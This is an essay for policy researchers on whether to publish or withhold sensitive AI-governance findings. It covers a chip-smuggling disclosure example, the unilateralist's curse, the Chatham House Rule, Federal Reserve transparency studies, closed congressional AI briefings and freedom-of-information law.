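Briefing BIS and publishing after the fix prevents about five months of extra smuggling compared with publishing now. Telling nobody is the worst choice, and it lets the resellers who already use the gap continue for the full two years, whereas a fix would stop them after six months.

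Never publishing protects against this gap no better than publishing after the fix. Permanent secrecy could still be right if customs services in other countries have the same weakness and have not repaired it. Otherwise, it only takes away the researcher's way to pressure BIS if the bureau does nothing.

That pressure matters because she cannot be sure that BIS will act. If she plans to stay silent whatever happens, a private briefing is better than immediate publication only if the chance of BIS ignoring her is below about 53%. If she instead tells BIS that she will publish after six months in any case, and publication would make it act within another six, the threshold rises to about 84%.

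The result depends on the invented inputs. If smugglers had a 30% chance of finding the gap each month, they would have an 88% chance of finding it before the fix, and briefing first would save only about two months. If publicity also made BIS act in two months instead of six, immediate publication would be the better choice. The researcher should therefore focus on estimating how fast smugglers learn and how fast the bureau moves with and without publicity. The calculation also treats all months as equal, though a smuggler with a large order waiting could do more damage in one month than several small resellers in a year.

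### What published smuggling studies show

The example assumes that smugglers learn from think-tank reports. Several detailed published studies of chip smuggling allow at least a rough check of that assumption.

In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, described how large-scale smuggling might work, at a time when they thought only hundreds of controlled chips a year were getting through. They named ten countries as likely routes and described two ways to obtain chips in quantity, through many shell companies that place small orders or through a few genuine cloud companies that buy in bulk as a front. A related study from the same month, by CNAS (2023), relied on public data as much as possible and on the authors' judgement for the rest. Harithas, in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a study from another Washington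 think tank, divided smuggling into four stages and identified 11 potential tactics, along with countermeasures such as a certification scheme for distributors. A US House committee released its own investigation in April 2026, which it announced in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026).

Smuggling then grew sharply. The research group Epoch AI estimates that around 170,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 (*Diversion and resale*, 2026). Its median estimate for the total smuggled by the end of 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

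There are better explanations for this sequence than that the 2023 papers served as a handbook. The Commerce Department tightened the export controls in October 2023, the same month the papers appeared, and Epoch AI says this increased the incentive to smuggle. Smugglers are also unlikely to have got their methods from a policy paper, because the methods were already familiar. Grunewald and Fist describe a long history of smuggling American technology into China, and most of the Chinese sellers whom journalists interviewed said they used foreign shell companies and simple tricks such as labelling shipments as tea or toys.

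The studies did not lead to a quick defence either. Grunewald and Aird's two most confident recommendations in 2023 were a register of who owns controlled chips outside the United States and a larger budget for BIS. Grunewald and Fist were still asking for much the same in June 2025. The private head start in the numerical example would be worth much less for a gap that takes years to close, because smugglers would probably find the gap in the meantime.

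The studies offer little guidance on what to withhold. In the main text of its report, Epoch AI names companies and individuals from indictments and press investigations and does not mention withholding anything. Grunewald and Fist published an overview of the sales listings they found and the code for their estimate, and their executive summary does not mention withholding anything either. They say they lack names and serial numbers because outside researchers cannot see private business records and collecting evidence inside China could bring retaliation from the authorities. The invented chip researcher does have serial numbers, so she has to make a decision that Epoch AI, Grunewald and Fist largely avoided.

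These published studies are also a biased sample, because a study of chip smuggling that someone withheld as too dangerous would not appear on this list. They show that experienced researchers and a committee of Congress thought it acceptable to describe smuggling tactics in general terms, but not how often others made the opposite choice.

### When several people hold the same finding

The chip researcher may not be the only person who knows about the gap. A journalist, a former inspector or an analyst at another think tank could also have noticed it, and any of them could publish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a harmful release is more likely when several people can each publish independently, even if they all mean well.

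In their model, *N* people each estimate the value of some action, such as publishing. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and each person acts if their estimate is positive. Suppose publishing would do harm, and each person independently has a probability *p* of mistakenly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 10%, that chance is 10% with one person and 65% with ten, because the outcome depends only on the most optimistic person's estimate.

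The best-known case Bostrom and colleagues give is from the late 1970s, when only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and printed it because they believed secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy.

Limited circulation can make this problem worse, because everyone who receives a private memo or draft becomes another holder. The 65% is a worst case in one respect, because it holds only if the ten make their mistakes independently. People who trained together and read the same things tend to make the same mistakes, and if all ten always judged alike, the chance would fall to 10%.

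Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. The simplest way is to find the others who hold the finding and compare reasons, though this is difficult if the finding is too sensitive to discuss. Someone who cannot reach the others can demand a larger expected benefit before publishing. In one version of the model, a person should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations of the typical error when there are two holders, and 1 standard deviation when there are four. The holders can also vote. If each of ten has an independent 10% chance of wrongly favouring release, the chance that six or more do so is about one in 7,000. A holder who cannot organize a vote can try to imagine the result and follow it.

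The same arithmetic applies in reverse when anyone can block publication. Suppose releasing a finding would do good, but ten reviewers must all approve it and each has a 10% chance of wrongly seeing a danger. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. An organization that sends each draft to ten cautious colleagues and cuts whatever any of them dislikes will suppress a lot of harmless work. It would do better to let the decision rest with a majority, or with one person who is chosen as part of its release procedure and has heard all the objections.

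Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support them. Much of what people now consider progress came from individuals who ignored the majority around them. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so an imagined vote among them would have kept the papers secret. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against the whole argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than those who did damage. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg.

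Publishing governance research is often more like Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers than like publishing the design of a bomb. When a finding shows that an agency is weak, the insiders who would vote on its release may be the people it embarrasses. A researcher who imagines such a vote should include people with no stake in the agency's reputation, such as legislators who oversee it or competent researchers elsewhere.

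### Is public strategy research usually hazardous?

Some people would go further and keep most research on AI strategy private. This research covers what governments, companies and others should aim for as AI develops, and in what order they should act. In an online debate, one participant argued that public strategy work probably does harm, because good work creates information hazards and bad work causes confusion. Others thought this far too strong and named public work they considered valuable, including the paper on the unilateralist's curse. The sceptic replied that these examples had come out of private discussion, so they did not show that open discussion works.

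The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the reply allows for research that begins in private and is later published. Neither half of the sceptic's argument supports keeping the results secret. Weak work causes confusion in private too, because a weak memo confuses the officials who can act on it and nobody else sees the mistake. Good strategy work is hazardous only if an opponent would gain by reading it. An opponent might gain from a paper about what concessions a government should accept in a treaty negotiation, but is unlikely to gain from one about how to recruit staff for an AI regulator, though both count as strategy. Authors can ask the five questions about each paper without judging the whole field.

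People can also use the word "hazard" for things that are not dangerous. Bostrom's list includes embarrassment, which he defines as distress or reputational damage from the disclosure of embarrassing facts. By that definition, almost any criticism of a government agency carries an information hazard, so a researcher who tells a funder that a report was "too hazardous to publish" may mislead the funder while telling the truth. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have good reason to be sceptical when insiders say their dealings need protection.

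Weak work should be treated separately, because the definition covers only true information. An author who suspects a finding is wrong should check it or drop it. Calling the finding hazardous keeps it from reviewers who might have found the error, and may make it seem more important than it is.

A simple safeguard is to write down, before deciding whether to publish, who would misuse the finding, what they would learn from it and what harm would follow. Biologists argued over the same points when deciding whether to redact research on H5N1 bird flu. If the author can name only an official who would look bad, the real reason for withholding the finding is probably to keep access to officials, and the author should record that as the reason.

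## Closed meetings, candour and room to negotiate

Some findings are safe to publish but hard to discuss in public. People who close a meeting for this reason expect participants to speak more frankly when nobody can quote them, and to change their minds more easily when their own side is not watching.

### What the Chatham House Rule allows

The Chatham House Rule forbids revealing a speaker's affiliation as well as the names of speakers and guests. Any group can adopt it for all or part of a meeting, and Chatham House does not enforce it at other organisations' meetings. The ban on naming people covers "any other participant", so a researcher may say that she herself attended.

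The Rule gives participants more freedom to use what they hear than some of them realize. In May 2015, Benoît Cœuré, a board member of the European Central Bank, spoke under the Rule at a dinner whose guests included hedge fund managers. He said the bank would speed up its bond purchases over the following weeks. The bank published the speech only the next morning, and currency and bond markets moved. The guests had several hours to trade on the news without breaking the Rule. The chip researcher would face the same problem if an employee of a server reseller came to her roundtable.

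Going off the record is stricter than the Chatham House Rule, but Chatham House's *Code of conduct* bars only the publication of off-the-record remarks, so an official can still act on what he hears. Even experienced people can confuse the two. Clapperton, a media trainer, describes a senior banker who argued fiercely online that the Rule guaranteed complete secrecy.

Organizations also use different versions of the Rule. In March 2001, the version on Chatham House's website also barred participants from mentioning that they had received the information at a meeting of the institute. The institute dropped this clause when it revised the Rule in 2002. Chatham House's *Our history* prints today's wording beside the year 1927, so a reader would not notice the change. *The Chatham House Rule*, from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, and Continuity Forum's *The Chatham House Rule explained*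 both still include the dropped clause.

| Terms | May participants publish the content? | May they name the speaker? | May they mention the meeting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatham House Rule, current wording | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatham House Rule, older wording | Yes | No | No |
| Off the record | No | No | Only if the group agrees |

Under the older wording, a researcher could write only that an official had admitted inspectors rarely return. Under the current wording, she can add that the official said so at a closed roundtable on export controls in September. These details help readers judge the claim, but they also help anyone trying to identify the official.

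### When leaving out the name is not enough

Suppose 12 people attend the September roundtable and only one of them has worked in a licensing office. The published summary reports that "one participant recalled approving most applications within a day". It names nobody, but everyone who knows the guest list can identify the speaker. Chatham House's answers to common questions, reprinted in a handout for a 2024 conference on ammonia energy, cover this case: nobody should do anything that identifies, "either explicitly or implicitly", who said what.

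Whoever writes the summary can check each remark by asking how many people in the room could have made it. If only one could have, the writer can cut the remark, make it more general, or ask the speaker for permission to keep it. Labels such as "Participant A" are risky even if each remark is harmless alone, because a reader could identify A by combining A's remarks about customs law and Singapore. Participants can also expose a speaker by elimination, for example if 11 of the 12 people present tell a reporter that they did not make the remark.

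Some meetings are held quietly but without confidentiality rules, which leaves speakers unprotected. In 2026, members of the US House of Representatives met with little publicity to discuss their worries about AI. A press account reposted by Rep. Min's office names the members and describes their concerns, including one member's fear that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive government data. A researcher who speaks at such an event should assume that her remarks may be published under her name unless the organizer has set other terms.

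### Running a closed meeting

Chatham House holds most of its own meetings on the record. Its code reserves the Rule for meetings where people might otherwise feel constrained by loyalty to an employer, a party or a government, and calls it unsuitable when everyone is happy with publicity. An organizer who does need it can take these steps:

1. Put the terms in writing. The code says participants should know from the outset whether the Rule covers all or part of the meeting, and that the organizer should read it out in full or send it in advance. Sending the text also settles which version applies. A researcher can present published work on the record and close only the discussion.
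2. Settle the attendance list. Chatham House says that the list should not circulate beyond the participants, though organizers sometimes have to name a speaker in publicity. Resources for the Future (RFF), a Washington think tank, explains in its overview of the Chatham House Rule that it limits the emailing of speaker lists and agendas so that nobody can forward them.
3. Decide who takes notes. RFF never records a confidential meeting except to help its note-taker, and the notes omit names and affiliations whether a person or an AI system writes them. The organizer should also ask guests to switch off their own transcription apps, which may store voices and names on another company's servers.
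4. Agree on what the public will see. This might be only the date and subject, as with GovAI's roundtable, or a summary of the arguments. Continuity Forum promises that its reports will contain nothing that could reasonably help to identify a contributor.
5. Clear the summary. Each participant gets a draft and a deadline, and checks whether it reports his or her own remarks accurately and without identifying anyone. One editor then decides. If every participant could veto any sentence, little of interest would remain, for the reason Bostrom and colleagues gave about groups in which anyone can block publication.
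6. Say what happens after a breach. Chatham House can expel members who break the Rule, and Continuity Forum excludes offenders from later meetings. Most organizers have no other sanction, because the Rule is not legally binding.

Even with these steps, the law requires many committees that advise American agencies to meet in public. The code also says the Rule should not conflict with competition law, so AI companies could not use the Rule to protect a discussion of prices.

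RFF's participants have used such meetings to find out where other organizations stand and to learn about an issue without attracting attention. RFF thinks the Rule matters most to groups that are considering a position far from their usual allies'. An AI company that privately favours licensing, or a campaign group that would accept less than a ban, is in this situation.

### The case for bargaining behind closed doors

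*Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage, 2004) uses a game-theoretic model to explain why this might be so. The model compares public and private negotiations in which representatives bargain for people who cannot be sure of their loyalty.

Suppose BIS wants unannounced second inspections of data centres in another country, and that country's trade minister has promised voters never to allow them. During the talks, the minister learns that accepting inspections at one day's notice, in return for faster chip licences, would serve his country well. If voters are watching, they see only that he has retreated, and can't tell whether he found a good bargain or cares more about pleasing Washington. Whether or not he is loyal, he therefore holds to his public position so that voters will think he is. The talks fail, although both countries would have preferred the deal.

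When the meeting is closed, voters judge only the result, so neither minister gains from posturing. The loyal minister can make the trade, but the disloyal one can give away more than voters would have accepted, and voters may never learn that a better deal was available.

A simple calculation can weigh the danger that talks fail in public against the danger that a disloyal minister makes a bad deal in private. Suppose a good deal is worth 10 to the minister's country, a bad one made by a disloyal minister is worth 2, and no deal is worth nothing. Talks fail 40% of the time in public and 10% in private, and no minister dares to make a bad deal in public. Public talks are then worth 6 on average. If *q* is the chance that the minister is disloyal, private talks are worth 0.9 × (10 − 8*q*), which exceeds 6 as long as *q* is below about 42%. If public talks fail only 20% of the time, the threshold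 drops to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but they show that voters with good reason to distrust their negotiators should be more reluctant to let them negotiate in private.

Negotiators may also posture to look competent. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* models bargainers whose employers are unsure how well they can judge what the other side will accept. When employers can watch the whole negotiation, the bargainers who are worse at this become more aggressive to seem more skilled. Employers in the model always see the outcome, even when the talks are private, so the argument supports private talks only if the resulting agreement is published.

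The World Trade Organization provides some evidence of the drawbacks of closed meetings. Its dispute procedure begins with private consultations, and earlier research suggests that governments settle more often in private. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* looks at trade in individual products after disputes from 1995 onward, and argues that this privacy also lets governments strike deals that harm others, who may be countries outside the talks. In the inspection example, the two governments might agree to check data centres owned by a third country's firms more strictly than their own.

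In *Deliberation behind Closed Doors* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Naurin compared how business lobbyists argued in public and in private in Brussels and Sweden. He found little sign that publicity made them more public-spirited. Even in private, they defended their demands as good for society, presumably because officials need reasons they can repeat to colleagues. In public, lobbyists also have to show their own members that they are fighting for their interests. But their language does not reliably reveal their motives, and a lobbyist who appeals to the public interest in a private letter may still win something the public would oppose.

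Researchers rarely negotiate for anyone, so protecting a bargaining position is only a narrow reason for them to stay silent. Until the talks end, the chip researcher might hold back an estimate of the weakest inspection terms BIS could accept. She has no such reason to withhold the evidence that inspectors do not return, which the other side may already have.

### What happened when the Federal Reserve's committee lost its privacy

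The best evidence on candour comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the group within the US Federal Reserve that sets interest rates. Its 19 members meet in private eight times a year. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, but most members thought the minutes were the only record kept. In October 1993, the committee's chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed under pressure from Congressman Henry Gonzalez that the archives held nearly verbatim transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay and later extended the policy to future meetings, so members had to assume that anyone could eventually read what they said.

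Alan Greenspan warned Congress that if members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee knew their half-formed ideas would be made public, the record of their meetings would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether committee members became less willing to disagree. Because votes were nearly always unanimous or close to it, they instead used 1,205 preferences that Meade had recorded from the transcripts for 1989 to 1997, noting whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate or argued for a higher or lower one. Members voiced less dissent after they learned of the transcripts, as Greenspan's warning implied.

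Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for both benefits and costs of transparency. They argued that a member who expects outsiders to read the transcript has a reason to prepare better, which they called discipline, and a reason to avoid standing out, which they called conformity. They separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members reported on the economy, usually from material they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare.

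The table shows the average change per member per meeting in the discussion of the economy. It compares the four years before and after November 1993 and covers only the 19 people who were members when the transcripts came to light. The earlier averages are calculated from the changes and percentages that Hansen and colleagues report. A p-value is the probability of finding a change at least this large if there had been no real change.

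| Measure | Average before | Change | Percentage change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | About 600 | +56.7 | +9.5% | 0.076 |
| Separate statements | About 5 | −0.52 | −10% | 0.162 |
| Questions | About 1.6 | −0.04 | −2.5% | 0.659 |
| Numbers written in digits | About 7 | +3.71 | +53.2% | 0.003 |

Members used about four more numbers per meeting, an increase of about 40% even after allowing for their longer speeches. The changes in the number of statements and questions in this part of the meeting could easily be due to chance. In the policy discussion, however, members spoke at greater length but made fewer statements and asked fewer questions. Hansen and colleagues describe the meetings as less interactive and more scripted.

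These comparisons could mislead because the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which might have removed short interruptions. The economy also changed, and economists in general were starting to discuss interest rates in more technical terms. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings. Editing or a recession would affect everyone, but a newcomer still building a reputation should care more about the transcript than a veteran.

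Newer members did react more strongly, and differently in the two parts of the meeting. When reporting on the economy, they used more figures and covered more topics than before, relative to their experienced colleagues. In the policy discussion, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. They seem to have become both more disciplined and more conformist.

To weigh discipline against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how far other members took up the topics each speaker raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly over what Greenspan talked about. This suggests that their remarks contained more useful information, and Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline was at least as important as conformity. But a member may take up a topic without learning anything from it, and the researchers did not test whether the committee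 set better interest rates.

Another possibility is that real disagreement moved to private conversations before the meetings. Greenspan visited the other governors individually beforehand to explain which way he was leaning, and a member with doubts could raise them then. This probably does not explain the results, because they became stronger when Hansen and colleagues looked only at the regional bank presidents, who worked in other cities and had fewer chances for such talks.

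### What carries over to AI policy

The committee's meetings stayed closed after 1993, so the studies compare private meetings with and without a transcript released years later. They do not show what would happen if an organizer let in cameras. A live audience might encourage more posturing than the prospect of being read five years later. The transcripts also named every speaker. A summary under the Chatham House Rule names no one, which gives participants less reason to conform, but they also get no public credit for preparing well and no blame for a careless claim.

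The committee's members were experts who met regularly and made a decision at the end. But at an AI roundtable, a junior analyst may meet senior officials for the first time and never see them again. Like the committee's newer members, she still has most of her reputation to make, so I expect her to gain the most from anonymity.

The difference between the two parts of the Federal Reserve meetings is easier to apply to AI governance briefings than any of the percentages. Publicity seems to have improved how people presented evidence but made them more cautious about disagreeing. An organizer could ask each participant for two signed pages of evidence to publish, then hold the discussion under the Chatham House Rule. Closing the entire meeting would give up the benefit that the Federal Reserve studies found in publicity.

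### Closed meetings about AI

The US Senate came fairly close to this arrangement in 2023. That summer, senators attended closed briefings on AI. NewsNation's *US Congress has briefing to discuss risks, benefits of AI* quotes the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, saying that one of them had shown "how difficult the task is", a remark that gave the public very little information. Between September and December, he and three colleagues from both parties then held nine AI Insight Forums. More than 60 senators attended the first, where the guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman as well as union and civil rights leaders.

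The forums kept out reporters and the public, but the organizers announced the guests, and many guests' written statements appeared online. Schumer told reporters that all the guests at the first forum had raised their hands when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. Senator Josh Hawley objected that the largest technology companies were advising Congress in private, and Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that senators could not question them openly. In May 2024, the four organizers published a policy roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development.

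Outsiders could read the guests' prepared arguments in the published statements, but they could not see how those arguments held up under questioning, as they could have at a public hearing. The argument that privacy would encourage candour was also weak at the first forum, because company heads spoke in front of rivals and dozens of senators, any of whom could talk to the reporters outside.

The European Union published much more of its work on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a document that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and almost 1,000 people and organizations registered to take part. The EU published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025. The working groups met without the public present, and companies that build the models had extra workshops with the experts leading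 the drafting.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, objected that these workshops gave the companies privileged access. The published drafts could not settle the dispute, because readers could see that the third draft had moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks companies had to assess to a list of optional ones, but not who had asked for the change or why. The organizers could have published a note of each workshop that listed the requested changes without naming the companies, which would have protected the speakers while letting other participants answer the arguments.

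Unofficial talks between Chinese and Western experts have a better reason to be private, since participants may face trouble at home if they seem to concede something to the other side. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together scientists from China and the West since October 2023. The discussions are private, but participants publish joint statements under their own names. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, signatories including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao called for red lines, such as a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The public can hold the scientists to what they agreed on, but doesn't learn which proposals they rejected.

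Other talks stayed hidden for longer. In January 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. Participants in such meetings cannot bind their governments, so these closed talks are less objectionable than those in Brussels, where the code affected how companies complied with a law. Outsiders may still wonder whether an expert is speaking for himself or passing on an official position, and they can't tell from a joint statement.

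In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders invited members of Congress from both parties to a closed briefing on the dangers of AI. Curi's *Scoop: Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing* (2026) reported the plan in Axios a week in advance. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) named the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who would speak for an hour.

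The briefing on 16 September was not a formal hearing, so nobody testified under oath and there was no transcript (HuffPost Greece, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026). The public knows only what participants told reporters afterwards. Hinton said that AI was already designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed down. Warren said Congress had only the last few minutes left to gain meaningful control over AI agents. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be reason to take the danger seriously, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution. He had also attended one of the closed briefings in 2023, when he was hesitant to pass any AI legislation.

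Hinton's most quoted remark was his answer when asked how long Congress had to act: "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." News outlets disagree about whether he said this during the briefing or afterwards. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) places it during the briefing, while HuffPost Greece and the South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *'AI 대부' 힌턴* (2026), place it afterwards. All three rely on NBC News. The difference is small, but it would matter if a legislator later claimed that nobody had given Congress a deadline. The speakers could have prevented the confusion by publishing their opening remarks.

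Hinton had little need for privacy. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, and he repeated his warning to reporters that evening. Privacy was more useful to the legislators, who could ask basic questions without appearing ignorant on television. Even with that privacy, Kennedy was the only Republican who attended, according to SBS. None of these reports mentions an objection to the secrecy. The dispute they describe was over legislation, when Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to speed through a bill meant to stop AI agents from escaping human control.

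Meanwhile, senators from both parties were negotiating a separate AI bill. Before the briefing, Semafor reported that support was growing behind the scenes, while progressives were publicly demanding stricter rules. Senator Ted Cruz said the week of the briefing that it was still unclear whether the parties could agree. Stasavage's model implies that the negotiators would have more freedom to compromise than colleagues who had already announced their demands, such as Sanders. On 23 September, a week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Semafor had reported his plan for the bill before the briefing took place, so Hinton's warning in the Capitol cannot have prompted it.

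## What the law keeps private, opens or restricts

The Chatham House Rule binds only the people who agree to it, so it doesn't stop a reporter from asking a government department for a memo that a researcher left after a private briefing. The law determines whether the department must release it. Other laws limit how much a charity may spend on influencing legislation and what technical information a researcher may send abroad. This section is not legal advice. Several of these rules have changed in recent years, so anyone who depends on one should check the current text or ask a lawyer.

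### A memo to an American agency

Under the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966, anyone may ask a federal agency for its records. A private memo normally becomes an agency record once the agency has it on file, even if the author marked it "confidential". The agency must then release it on request unless one of the Act's nine exemptions applies.

Agencies protect their internal discussions with Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers memos and letters within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not normally obtain. It lets officials exchange drafts and recommendations before a decision without expecting them to become public. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, reports that agencies have generally cited it 60,000 to 70,000 times a year since 2013.

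This exemption often does not cover outside advice, because the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in March 2001 that it protects only communications within the government. In *Department of Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Assn*, the Interior Department was deciding how to divide a river's water in Oregon and California, and the Klamath Tribe sent it several papers supporting the tribe's claims. Irrigators who stood to lose water asked to see the papers. The department replied that tribes would be less candid if outsiders could read what they wrote. The Court accepted that this was plausible but ruled unanimously for the irrigators, because the tribe was an outsider seeking a benefit at other people's expense.

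The Court did not decide whether a hired consultant's report can count as internal. Several appeals courts have said it can, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, and a seventh joined them in 2021. The consultant need not be paid. In 2008, an appeals court protected advice from volunteers whom the military had consulted about rules for trying terrorism suspects. The consultant may also have strong opinions. In 2009, another court protected advice from a man with "deep-seated views" because he gained nothing from the decision except the satisfaction of seeing officials follow his advice. In these cases, the agency had asked for the advice, and the adviser was doing much the same job as an employee.

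The chip researcher has a weak claim to this protection if she emails BIS without an invitation. Her claim is stronger if the bureau first asks for her analysis, preferably in writing. It weakens again if a chip company funds her and would gain from rules that hurt its rivals, because her position is then closer to the tribe's.

Agencies can no longer use the protection for deliberations to withhold a memo once it is 25 years old. Congress added this limit to the Freedom of Information Act in 2016, and the Department of Justice's *Exemption 5* gives the current wording. The same amendments require an agency to foresee some harm from disclosure before it withholds a record.

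The researcher's evidence may be better protected from disclosure than her recommendations. Separate exemptions cover records whose release would interfere with law enforcement or expose a confidential source, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 restricts the release of information that BIS obtains in an investigation. Agencies must still release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. She could therefore put the serial numbers in one document and the case for a second inspection in another, and assume that a reporter will eventually read the second. She should leave the name of the distributor's employee out of both so that BIS can't release it.

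### A memo to a legislator or the White House

Congress is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act (Congressional Research Service, 2020), so nobody can use the Act to get a private memo from a senator's office. But the senator can publish it. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, which Ellsberg had leaked, at a subcommittee meeting and placed the rest in its record. The next year, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for this. A researcher who briefs a legislator instead of an agency is therefore relying on one office's discretion, rather than a statute, to keep the memo private.

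If the senator forwards the researcher's memo to BIS and asks for an explanation, anyone may then request BIS's copy. An agency cannot use the Act's exemptions to withhold a record from Congress, although the Congressional Research Service says that other law, such as executive privilege, may still allow it to refuse.

An appeals court ruled in 1996 that the National Security Council, which helped write the rule on remote access to chips, is not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. Its papers fall under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, and the public generally can't request them until five years after the president leaves office. Some advice can stay closed for longer, though POGO puts the limit for deliberative presidential records at 12 years. A private memo to the Council will therefore probably stay closed to anyone outside government until after the policy it concerns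 has ended.

### Britain and the European Union

Section 35 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000, in force since January 2005, lets a department withhold any information it holds that relates to forming or developing government policy, including memos from outside advisers. The department must still weigh the public interest in releasing a memo, and its case for secrecy usually weakens once ministers have settled the policy.

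Section 41 exempts information that a department received in confidence, if the person who supplied it could successfully sue over its release. The content must be private, and the department must have received it in circumstances that created a duty to protect it, so labelling it "confidential" is not enough. The exemption would probably cover serial numbers supplied by a frightened employee, but it would be very unlikely to cover a recommendation to hire more inspectors.

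The Act applies to the House of Commons and the House of Lords but not to individual members, so a letter to an MP is as hard to obtain as one to an American senator. Departments also publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organizations, so a briefing can leave a public record even without a memo.

EU Regulation 1049/2001, which took effect in December 2001, gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents held by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, including those they receive from outsiders. Before a decision, an institution can refuse to release an outside memo if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. After the decision, this exception protects only opinions meant for use within the institution, so a think tank's memo no longer qualifies. The institution normally consults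 the author of an outside document before releasing it, but the author cannot veto the release.

This timing matters for disputes like the one over the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in which readers could not tell who had asked to move discrimination to the optional list. Anyone in the EU can now request the written submissions the Commission holds from the drafting period. The Commission might still withhold some to protect companies' commercial interests, and a request cannot reveal what people only said aloud in a workshop.

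### Advice from a group

American law treats advice from a committee differently from advice from one person. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in October 1972 and reorganized its text in December 2022. The Act, which appears in the United States Code as *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), covers any committee, panel or similar group that the President or an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice. Such a group must announce its meetings in advance and open them to the public. Its minutes must list everyone present, and anyone may inspect the papers it receives unless they are exempt under the Freedom of Information Act.

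An organizer therefore can't promise the Chatham House Rule to members of one of these committees. The head of the agency can close part of a meeting, but only for reasons the law recognizes, which they must state in writing. The Act exempts committees that advise the CIA or the Federal Reserve, and those that advise the Director of National Intelligence if the Director finds that national security requires it. It doesn't apply to groups that advise Congress, so senators could hold the closed AI briefings of 2023 and 2026 without any of these steps.

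Most private briefings of agencies also fall outside the detailed rules on federal advisory committees, which the General Services Administration rewrote in December 2025. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) lists the exclusions, which include meetings with one person, roundtables where officials want individual opinions instead of a consensus, meetings with an existing advocacy group that has already formed its views, and committees that outsiders create and the executive branch does not control.

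If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invites six chip experts to a single meeting and asks each for an opinion, the Federal Advisory Committee Act probably does not apply. If BIS brings the same six together every month and asks for joint recommendations, it has probably created an advisory committee, which may not meet until the bureau has filed a charter. An agency that wants private advice therefore has a reason to keep its experts from reaching a group position, even though a joint recommendation might be more useful than six separate ones.

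The regulations also generally do not apply to a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee, so the detailed work can take place in private and be nearly finished when it reaches the parent committee's public meeting.

The *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997*, enacted that December, set separate rules for the National Academy of Sciences, whose expert committees often advise the government. The United States Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences* bars an agency from using advice from an Academy committee that the agency managed or controlled. In return for this independence, the committee can deliberate in private, though meetings where it gathers information from outsiders are normally open.

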